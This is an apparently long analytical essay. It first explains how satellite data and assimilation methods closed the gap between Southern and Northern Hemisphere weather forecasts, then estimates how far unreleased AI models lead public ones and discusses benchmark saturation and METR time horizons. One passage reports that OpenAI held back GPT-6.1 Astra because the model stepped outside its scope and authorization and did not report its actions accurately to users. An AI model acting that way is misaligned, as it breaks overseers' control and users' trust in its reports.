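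Different centres' estimates of the present state of the atmosphere also became more alike. In the southern winter of 1998, the ECMWF and UK Met Office analyses of the 500 hPa height differed by 29.7 metres over the Southern Hemisphere and 10.6 metres over the Northern. Five years later the differences were 10.7 and 5.5 metres. Two centres could agree because they make the same mistakes, but Simmons argues that their short-range forecast errors would then be strongly correlated, and they were not. He estimates that ECMWF's analyses by then had an error of 4 to 5 metres, about half the measurement error of a balloon.

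### Forecasts without satellites

An observing-system experiment reruns past forecasts without one kind of data to measure what that data contributes. Zapotocny, Jung and colleagues used a typical design in *A Two-Season Impact Study of Satellite and In Situ Data*. They ran the US global system at its operational resolution over two 45-day periods in 2003, once with all the data, once without satellite data, and once with only satellite data, leaving out sources such as balloons, aircraft, ships and land stations. They ignored the first 15 days of each period because the background still contained information from the withheld data.

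In January and February, the five-day southern forecast scored 0.79 with all the data and just under 0.50 without satellite data. Without satellites, southern forecasts stayed above 0.6 for about four days instead of about seven. In the north, removing the satellite data hurt forecasts about as much as removing all the other data, up to day five. In August and September, a five-day forecast with satellite data was about as good as a four-day forecast without it in the north, and a two-and-a-half-day forecast without it in the south.

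Le Marshall, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *The considerable impact of earth observations from space on numerical weather prediction*, repeated the exercise for two periods with two operational models. In the Southern Hemisphere, a one-day forecast without satellite data was, on average, as accurate as a four-day forecast with it. In the Northern Hemisphere, satellite data made it possible to forecast about 1.6 times as far ahead with the same accuracy.

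The southern gain from one day to four is a factor of four, but that factor probably does not hold at longer ranges. Zapotocny and colleagues' experiment also showed a three-day gain, from four days to seven, which is a factor of only 1.75. A later summary, *An Analysis of the Benefit of Earth Observations from Space* (Le Marshall, Lee and colleagues, 2014), puts the southern gain at two and a half to three days, which fits both results. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Jung and Le Marshall worked on both sets of experiments.

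Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude (2005), in *Global observations and forecast skill*, looked at how forecasters would manage with only part of the observing system. They made analyses from three reduced sets of data, ran 360 seven-day forecasts from each, and compared them with a control run that used nearly everything. These are the results for the winter of 1990/91:

| Data used | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere |
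|---|---|---|
| Surface reports only | Starts with the error of a six-day control forecast | Little skill even at the start |
| Surface reports, balloons and aircraft | About 6 hours behind the control | Starts with the error of a 3.5-day control forecast |
| Satellites and surface pressure | About 24 hours behind | About 12 hours behind |

Australia and New Zealand, which have good balloon coverage, show why local observations are not enough. Forecasts there started out equally good with balloon or satellite data, but by day four the one without satellite data was a day behind. Bengtsson and colleagues suggest that the weather arriving by then came from upstream regions with few balloons.

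### Checking a forecast against an analysis

All three sets of experiments used the control run's analysis, which included the satellite data, as a stand-in for the true weather. This can favour the control forecasts, because they come from the same system as the analysis and share some of its errors. Bengtsson and colleagues give the extreme case of a centre with no observations, which would have to use its own forecast as its analysis, so the forecast would appear perfect.

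They also measured the effect by scoring their control forecasts against a separate US reanalysis. In the Southern Hemisphere, a two-day forecast scored against the control analysis looked better than a one-day forecast scored against the US reanalysis. By day six, the choice of analysis changed the error by less than 5%. Part of the early difference may come from faults in the US reanalysis, which had a much coarser grid.

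The effect therefore matters most for short forecasts from the control run. Le Marshall and colleagues' comparison uses a four-day control forecast, which should benefit much less. Simmons finds that after four or five days, new observations remove almost all trace of the earlier background from the analysis. A lasting bias in the satellite data would still distort the comparison. It would affect both the control forecast and the control analysis, so the forecast without satellites would appear wrong wherever it differed from that analysis.

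Balloon measurements offer a more independent check. Simmons and Hollingsworth found that the errors of ECMWF's southern forecasts also fell sharply when measured against balloon data, while the centre was making more use of satellites, so such a bias probably explains little of the gain. The check is weaker over the Southern Ocean, because southern balloon stations are mostly on land, away from the main storm belt. The Met Office's five-day southern error was 72 metres against analyses but only 53 to 57 metres against balloons.

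The experiments may also overstate the loss. Bengtsson and colleagues used the ERA-40 system, whose assumed background errors suited a well-observed atmosphere. Without satellites the background gets worse, so those settings give the remaining observations too little weight. They accept that retuning might have improved their surface-only run.

Early southern forecasts looked better than they were because centres scored them against southern analyses that had few observations to correct them. The true improvement is therefore probably larger than the published one. In one reanalysis, southern forecasts even seemed more accurate in the 1950s than twenty years later.

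### Old observations, modern methods

Both the observations and the methods changed between 1980 and 2000, so the record of daily forecasts mixes their effects. A reanalysis keeps the methods fixed. For the ERA-40 reanalysis, ECMWF ran a late-2001 version of its system on observations from September 1957 to August 2002. To save computing, it used 3D-Var instead of 4D-Var and a grid spacing of about 125 km instead of the roughly 40 km used in the daily forecasts. It then ran ten-day forecasts from these analyses, all with the same model.

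If the reanalysis forecasts for 1979 are better than those for 1978, either the observations improved or the weather was easier to predict, because the reanalysis uses the same methods for both years. The daily forecasts issued in 1980 and the reanalysis forecasts for 1980 start from much the same observations, so the difference between them mostly reflects the methods.

In the Northern Hemisphere, methods mattered more. Reanalysis forecasts for even the earliest years stayed above 60% for close to six days, considerably better than the forecasts ECMWF issued in 1980. The balloon network of the 1950s had collected more information than anyone at the time could use. March 1997 had 20% fewer balloon soundings than March 1958, but newer kinds of observation more than made up for the loss.

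For the south, Simmons looked at the region around Australia and New Zealand, which had enough stations to make its analyses fairly reliable in every decade. Even with modern methods, forecasts for the 1950s and 1960s were poor. They improved a little in the mid-1970s, with radiances from an early US satellite instrument, and jumped at the end of 1978, when an international observing campaign, the Global Weather Experiment, had brought in new satellite sounders, winds from geostationary satellites, and many more drifting buoys and aircraft reports. Because these all arrived together, the jump does not isolate the contribution of satellites. The experiments that leave out satellite data are better evidence for that.

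Reanalysis also has weaknesses. Some years are easier to forecast than others, and at longer ranges the best Northern Hemisphere scores came from 1981, not from a recent year. A fixed system can also produce false trends when its observations change. Bromwich and Fogt (2004) describe one such case, in which pressure around 70°S appeared to fall by more than 12 hPa over the reanalysis period, although no nearby station recorded such a fall. The false trend shrank somewhat after satellite soundings were added in the late 1970s.

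### What closed the gap

After 1978 satellites carried instruments that a modern system could use well, but southern forecasts took another twenty years to catch up with northern ones. Bengtsson and colleagues' experiment for 1990/91 is the most direct evidence that methods caused part of the delay. It used the much later ERA-40 system to analyse satellite data from that period, before the improved microwave sounder AMSU-A. Southern forecasts made from satellite and surface pressure data alone were only about 12 hours worse than the control, so the archive already held much of the information.

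Bauer and colleagues credit the convergence to variational methods, which made it practical to use raw radiances. Using them directly avoids the errors of retrieved profiles. Rabier, in *Importance of Data*, adds that errors in neighbouring raw radiances are less alike than errors in neighbouring retrievals, so a centre can use more closely spaced data without counting the same error many times.

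ECMWF's own tests allow a rougher division of the credit. Before adopting a change, the centre ran the new system alongside the old one and measured the difference. Simmons lists the changes that most reduced the error of one-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height. These are the ones up to the end of 2000, with the reductions in metres:

| Date | Main changes | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 4D-Var | 0.47 | 1.77 |
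| June 1998 | More detail from balloons, better screening, link to a wave model | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| March 1999 | More model layers in the stratosphere | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| May 1999 | Raw radiances from microwave sounders, including AMSU-A | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| October 1999 | Background errors from an ensemble, satellite wind data, better clouds and terrain | 1.49 | 2.31 |
| June 2000 | New error variances, more satellite data, better land and sea ice | 0.57 | 1.94 |
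| September 2000 | 4D-Var window extended to twelve hours | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| November 2000 | Finer grids for the model and analysis | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The southern reductions add up to 8.7 metres, close to the actual fall in error of 9.0 metres. Simmons and Hollingsworth made this comparison more carefully and concluded that the improvement came overwhelmingly from the changes to the system, not from a run of weather that was easy to forecast.

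The switch to 4D-Var accounts for about a fifth of the southern total, and the step that consisted only of raw radiances for about a tenth. Nearly half came from the packages of October 1999 and June 2000, which combined satellite data with new error estimates and a better model, so nobody can work out each part's contribution from the published totals. Each step also depended on the earlier ones. For example, the radiances of May 1999 went into a system that already had 4D-Var, and might have helped less without it.

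Evidence from other centres suggests that 4D-Var was not essential to the improvement. Southern Hemisphere forecasts from the Met Office and the US service also improved substantially in these years, and both centres reported benefits from 3D-Var and from using radiances directly. The Met Office did not adopt 4D-Var until 2004.

It is therefore too strong to say that satellite data did not matter until methods could use it. Even modern methods can do little for southern forecasts from before the satellite era, and Bengtsson and colleagues expect still better methods to improve those forecasts only marginally. But methods largely determined when the benefit of satellites arrived. Better methods in the north could draw on decades of good balloon data, while the south needed both the new data and methods that could use it.

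### The remaining gap

The Year of Polar Prediction, an international programme that increased observations near the poles, tested several global models during the southern summer of 2018–19. Bromwich, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *The Year of Polar Prediction in the Southern Hemisphere (YOPP-SH)*, found that southern forecasts still lagged behind northern ones, most of all at the poles. Beyond day four, Antarctic forecasts were 12 to 18 hours behind those for the southern extratropics as a whole, while Arctic forecasts were at most 6 hours behind those for the northern extratropics.

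*Winter Targeted Observing Periods during the Year of Polar Prediction* (Bromwich, Gorodetskaya and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same programme, says forecast skill outside the tropics is now almost equal in the two hemispheres. Forecasts for Antarctica, however, remain 8 to 10 years behind those for the Arctic. That gap narrowed sharply in the late 1990s, when centres began to assimilate microwave radiances, and has hardly changed since. The gap comes mainly from poor winter forecasts along the Antarctic coast. The 2020 paper tentatively attributes the Antarctic lag to sparse observations and an incomplete understanding of atmospheric processes.

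An additional observation helps most where the background is poor. A balloon measures the 500 hPa height to within about 10 metres, so its gain is 0.8 where the background error is typically 20 metres, but only 0.2 where it is 5 metres. ECMWF has noted that as forecasting systems improve, observations good enough to improve them further become harder to find.

Antarctic forecasts still have room for such gains. During the 2018–19 campaign, stations and ships launched 2,244 extra balloons, roughly doubling the usual number. Bromwich and colleagues ran two-day forecasts of a strong storm off West Antarctica with and without the extra balloon data. At one weather station on the storm's path, the average error in surface pressure was 2.8 hPa with the data and 4.6 hPa without. The researchers call this result, which comes from a single storm, preliminary.

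## Unreleased models and how far they are ahead of public ones

The hardest part of the present state of AI to observe is what happens inside a few companies. Nobody can rerun the history of AI without certain models, the way meteorologists rerun forecasts without satellite data, so the evidence on release lag consists of a few cases with known dates and one developer's unusually detailed account of a model it does not plan to release.

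### GPT-4, o1 and the olympiad model

Developers first train a large model to predict text, a long computation called pretraining, and then train it further and test its safety before release. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. He would have liked to know during those months that the model was more intelligent than one might have expected.

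His other large example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had rewarded it for correct answers in training, which taught it to reason at length in writing before answering and made it much better than earlier models in some areas. The project behind it, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, so OpenAI kept the advance to itself for about ten months.

In 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This model was separate from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that OpenAI did not intend to release the Olympiad model for months. Outsiders could record how well it did on one kind of problem but could not test it on anything else.

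### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Claude Mythos by accident. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which scored "dramatically higher" in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. Anthropic confirmed that a few customers were already testing it. On 7 April, Anthropic published its official account in a *System Card* (2026), a document describing the new model's abilities and risks.

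Outsiders therefore learned from the leak, twelve days early, that a large improvement had happened, but they had no test scores. Shlegeris notes that Anthropic published the model's test results one month after deploying it internally, so its staff had probably been using it since early March.

Benchmark scores give an estimate of how wrong an outsider would have been that month. The research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) reads the scores off Anthropic's graph. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, has about 153 points and Mythos Preview about 161. The earlier trend was a gain of about 15.5 points a year.

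Two months at that rate would have added 2.6 points, so a forecaster who extended the trend from Opus 4.6 to 7 April would have expected a score of 155.6. That is 5.4 points too low, or about four months of progress at the old rate. The secrecy lasted only about a month but happened to cover an unusually large jump.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that evaluators had tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The early one was a checkpoint, a copy saved during development, and its cybersecurity skills were very close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much stronger. Some outsiders who had seen only the early results concluded that the model was no great advance, which was true of the version they had seen. A weather centre would make a similar mistake if it recorded a 6 a.m. balloon reading as a noon one.

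Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme, citing the large increase in its capabilities (*How good is Mythos?*, 2026). In June 2026, the company released a new model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is restricted. Ordinary customers thus got a model of roughly the same class as Mythos Preview about three months after Anthropic's staff did, without some of its most sensitive abilities.

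### GPT-6.1 Astra and how to count the lag

OpenAI introduced *GPT-6 Astra* in early September 2026. Later that month it said it had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after that decision. OpenAI's explanation covered GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior and gave little information about its capabilities.

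These are the cases with usable dates:

| Model | Start of interval | End of interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known work, by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | Internal deployment, about early March 2026 | Published test results, 7 April 2026 | About 1 month |
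| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's decision to hold it back, late September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | Nearly 2 months |

In the table, the lag seems to shrink from seven or ten months to one or two, but part of this decline arises because the intervals start and end at different kinds of event. The GPT-4 interval starts at the end of pretraining, when the model was not yet the one people later bought, and the Q* interval starts at an early stage of the work that led to o1. If a model finished pretraining in January, finished the rest of its training in April and went on sale in June, its lag would be five months counted from the end of pretraining, as for GPT-4, but two months counted from the end of all training. The interval for Mythos Preview would be three months instead of one if it ended with the release of Fable 5.

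The lag also matters more at some times than at others. On the day a company releases its newest model, the public is not behind at all. If the company finishes a better model every four months and releases each one two months later, it has a better model than the public does half the time. In general, this fraction is the lag divided by the time between models, as long as the lag is shorter. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for about half of the 61 days between the release of Opus 4.6 and the system card.

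### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains the most detailed public account of an unreleased model. It was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic describes two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was the company's most capable model on 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and slightly more capable overall.

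Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic called the model a noticeable improvement for such work, though a smaller one than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model could be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Several of these reasons could hold at once. Anthropic's explanation also implies that unreleased models are a normal by-product of its research, so outsiders should expect some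 to exist even when they have heard of none.

Mowshowitz cites two measurements from the Risk Report. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. The other measurement uses CoBench, in which the model has to find the root causes of problems from Anthropic's own work that its staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, and it estimates that a model able to fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

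| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

At 15 points a year, the index lead of 1.5 points equals 1.2 months of progress. Mowshowitz also reads it as about a month.

The estimated lead depends on the assumed rate of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a rate of 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Opus 4.5 and 67.4 if it changed with Opus 4.6. At these rates the lead shrinks to about 19 days and 8 days, respectively. But the steeper rates come largely from the single jump to Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report shows the Opus models still on the old trend line and the Mythos models several months above it. That looks more like one large step than a lasting change in speed, so 15 points a year is the better rate to use.

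The lead is also small enough for ordinary measurement error to matter. Suppose each model's score has a typical error of 1 point and the two errors are unrelated. The difference then has a typical error of about 1.4 points, since the variances add, so the true lead could easily be close to zero or close to three points. That is equivalent to between a few days and a little over two months.

Nobody can convert the CoBench lead in the same way, because the published scores have no steady trend. Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview and scored 4.5 percentage points lower.

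### Why the two measures disagree

An index built from many benchmarks dilutes an improvement in a few of them. Suppose the index were a plain average over ten areas of skill, which is simpler than the real calculation. A model that gained five points in three areas and nothing in the other seven would gain 1.5 points overall. At 15 points a year, it would be four months ahead in those three areas but 1.2 months ahead on the index.

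Mowshowitz guesses that the index underestimates Model 2 because Anthropic had no reason to give an internal model broad general skills. Anthropic's statement that the model is worse than Mythos 5 in some areas fits this explanation, and so does the model's heavy use for coding. Some benchmarks in the index may also be too easy to measure further improvement.

The choice of CoBench problems probably enlarges the gap. If both models always solve half the problems on a test, removing that half doubles the gap between their scores. In that case, a lead of 12.5 percentage points on the hard half would have been 6.25 on the full test. Anthropic removed only problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, and has given no reason to think that the other two models solve all of them, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than in this example.

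The selection also disadvantages Mythos Preview by leaving out the problems that suit it best, yet Mythos Preview scored higher than Mythos 5. Either Mythos 5 is weaker at this kind of diagnosis or the test is noisy, and either way the 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is an unreliable measure. The lead over Mythos Preview is 8 points.

The index is more useful for predicting how good the next public models will be on a wide range of tasks, while CoBench is more useful for predicting whether AI will speed up AI research, because its problems come from such research. Model 2 covers about a quarter of the distance from Mythos Preview's score to the 85% mark, or over a third of the distance from Mythos 5's. A forecaster who knew only the 1.2-month figure would miss this. But CoBench tests finding the cause of problems that someone has already solved, which is only one part of research. It does not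 test choosing which problems to work on.

These figures were a month old when Anthropic published them, and by then it had released another model, Opus 5. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it said they had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities "of any model we have released". That wording excludes the unreleased Model 2, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether public models had caught up.

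### What a company's staff know

Shlegeris estimates the gap by imagining a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know a certain number of months from now. He asks how far ahead it would have to see to be as useful as the private information he would get by joining a frontier AI company. His median guess is 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave similar answers, but he is not very sure of the figure and would like someone to do a proper survey.

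At 15 points a year, 2.5 months equals about 3 index points, twice Model 2's lead over Mythos 5. But the two figures measure different things, because Shlegeris is estimating the value of information for making AI go well. He thinks the most important private information is about safety, such as how companies train their models to behave and what tends to go wrong, followed by advance knowledge of capabilities, with new algorithms and model designs last. He is also comparing employees with himself, and he talks to company researchers all the time and hears the rumours, so a forecaster who relies on published scores is probably further behind than he is.

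AI companies keep some information from their own staff. Shlegeris estimates that being a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. Employees mostly learn about other companies when news becomes public, although some companies follow rumours about their rivals closely.

People at AI companies can also misjudge what their rivals know and how well models will do. Shlegeris has heard that while OpenAI was keeping the training method behind o1 secret, it wrongly assumed that other companies knew about it. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most people, including employees of American AI companies, had expected.

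An employee of a leading AI company still has to guess what its competitors have not released. If each of three leading companies independently has a 50% chance, on a given day, of holding a model better than any it has released, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. An employee who knows that her own company has no such model still faces a 75% chance that at least one of the other two does. The chances are not independent, because companies time their releases partly in response to one another, but her position is much closer to an outsider's than her job would suggest.

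### Whether the gap will widen

Shlegeris expects employees' advantage to shrink in the near term because of competition. OpenAI's lead over its rivals is much smaller than it was after ChatGPT came out, and he doubts that the company could now keep a leading model to itself for seven months.

Later events support this. Palazzolo counts more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within a month in autumn 2026, in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*. The public lead also changed hands quickly. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 69.9%. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on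 a benchmark of professional work. A company that had held back its best model for seven months would have looked far behind in public.

Companies may release models often and still hold back their best ones. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how agents running an earlier version of Fable 5.2 rewrote an important internal service in another programming language. Anthropic's staff evidently had a version of the model for some time before customers did.

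Acharya and Delaney, by contrast, argue that companies increasingly hold systems considerably more capable than anything the public can use. Internal models are also the first to acquire dangerous skills, such as those useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they increasingly do the research that goes into the next generation. In 2025 their main example was the olympiad model. The cases since then strengthen their argument, because competition did not remove the reasons for holding models back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, and Anthropic built Model 2 without intending to sell it. Cost can also be a reason, as Anthropic's leaked draft described Mythos as expensive to run, and a company short of chips may prefer to use them for its own research.

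Shlegeris agrees that the gap could widen later. If one company's AI speeds up its research and it becomes confident that it is well ahead, it will be under less pressure to release its models. It could then use the best ones internally and sell weaker ones. Outsiders might learn less even from models that are released quickly, because companies increasingly sell finished products that make it hard to see what the underlying model is doing. He also expects gossip to dwindle. Disclosure laws or demands from employees could counteract these changes.

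Model 2 partly fits the future he describes. Anthropic uses it in research and does not sell it, but a lead of about a month is not the secure lead he has in mind. Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months does not account for Model 2 or GPT-6.1 Astra, because he wrote when Mythos Preview was available only to partners, before the disclosure of Model 2 and the decision to withhold Astra.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the gap in ability can grow even as the gap in time shrinks. If ability grows at a steady rate, the gap in ability is that rate multiplied by the lag. A lag of 2.5 months at 15.5 points a year leaves the public 3.2 points behind. If competition halves the lag while progress speeds up to 67.4 points a year, the highest rate estimated for early 2026, the public is 7 points behind. Shlegeris similarly warns that two months of information could be worth far more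 once AI progress accelerates.

Delaying the training of a new model tends to narrow the gap between unreleased and public models, because the public can catch up in the meantime. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the aim was to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Withholding a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, widens the gap.

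Outsiders can also use an announcement like Amodei's to limit their estimate. Anthropic did not have a model from that pretraining run in December 2026, although it could still have been improving existing models in other ways.

According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. If it releases a model ten weeks after finishing it, the wait reduces the time in which only Anthropic can use the model for AI research from ten weeks to eight.

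## When tests no longer measure the newest models

Outsiders may be unable to measure how capable a model is even after its release. When models solve nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated and can no longer separate better models from good ones, just as a thermometer that stops at 40 °C cannot give the temperature of an oven. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so anyone who tracks progress for longer has to combine several tests.

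### How a score becomes an estimate of ability

A percentage score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the model. Item response theory, a method for scoring exams and questionnaires, separates the two. In its simplest form, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

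The best estimate of a model's ability, θ, is the value that makes its actual results most probable. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, all of difficulty 0, and solves nine. If its chance of solving each task is p, the probability of that result is proportional to p⁹(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.9. The θ that gives this p is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or about 2.2.

If the model solves all ten tasks, the probability of that result is p¹⁰, where p is its chance of solving each task. This probability keeps rising as p approaches 1, which p reaches only at infinite ability, so the results set no upper limit on ability. They do set a lower limit, because a model with a 74% chance on each task would solve all ten only about 5% of the time, so the ability is probably above 1.

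A score of nine out of ten is also a poor measurement, though it gives a finite estimate. With n tasks of equal difficulty, the typical error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is 0.63 for a model that solves five of ten tasks and 1.05 for one that solves nine. To reduce the error to 0.63, an evaluator would need about 28 tasks if the model solves 90% of them, and about 250 if it solves 99%. Adding harder tasks is therefore much more useful than adding easy ones.

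### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Its index, the ECI, combines 41 of them, linked by models that have been tested on several. If one benchmark had been tested only on old models and another only on new ones, nobody could tell which was harder. A few models tested on both are enough to place the two benchmarks on one scale.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that gives the expected score at each value of the index. Suppose a model at 150 points is expected to score 50% on each of two benchmarks. The first has a steep curve, with expected scores of 92% at 155 points and 99% at 160. The second has a shallower curve, with 65% at 155, 78% at 160 and 92% at 170. If models gain 15 points a year, the first benchmark goes from half solved to saturated in eight months. The second remains useful for well over a year but is less sensitive to small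 differences between models.

Epoch publishes one score for each model, calculated from its best result on each benchmark. Because Epoch estimates model abilities and benchmark difficulties from the same table of results, adding a benchmark can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. A weather reanalysis revises old values in the same way.

Uncertainty in the scores makes the trend uncertain too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes an estimate that, on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was about 15.5 points a year, the newer one is about 29 and could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 43. This makes it less likely that the jump to Mythos Preview was a single step, and a rate near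 29 points a year now looks better than 15 for converting Model 2's lead into time.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In METR (2026), a post on the modelling assumptions, the formula is

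p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is a slope fitted to each model. The logarithm of h takes the place of ability and the logarithm of t that of difficulty. The main departure from item response theory is that METR takes the difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the models' results.

A horizon can be much longer than any task the model attempted. If β is 1 and a model solves nine of ten two-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 18 hours. The estimate also depends heavily on the slope β. METR's results for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, imply a slope near 0.6. At that slope, the same result on two-hour tasks would give a horizon of 78 hours.

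METR times its tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, usually finishes several times faster. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% chance of success, and warns that people overstate its precision.

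GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varies widely among tasks near that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person is evidently a rough measure of how hard it is for a model.

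The suite that METR has used since January 2026 has 228 tasks. METR (2026) counts 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but only 5 of those have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR calculates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 5 hours or 50.

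The January suite replaced one of 170 tasks, and METR retested some older models on it. These are some of the changes in the 50% horizon, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The estimate for the oldest model fell and those for the newer models rose, so progress looked faster. The horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

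In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. He refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model could go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that flat range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it. Some of the rapid growth in horizons between them may therefore come from the flat range rather than from faster gains in ability. A trend fitted to those years could overstate how quickly later models will improve.

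ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is consistent with Fithian, because a doubling time can be stable while the difficulty of each doubling varies. The models' horizons were less stable, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted people who attempted a task and failed, since the average of successful times leaves out those who might have needed longer. ErnestScribbler did not test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, those tasks look too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

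### Six estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval that Aigazine gives as 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR then found that a penalty mistakenly included in its fitting program had made every curve a little too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the estimated horizon of a model that already solves most of the tasks. The correction on 3 March reduced the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

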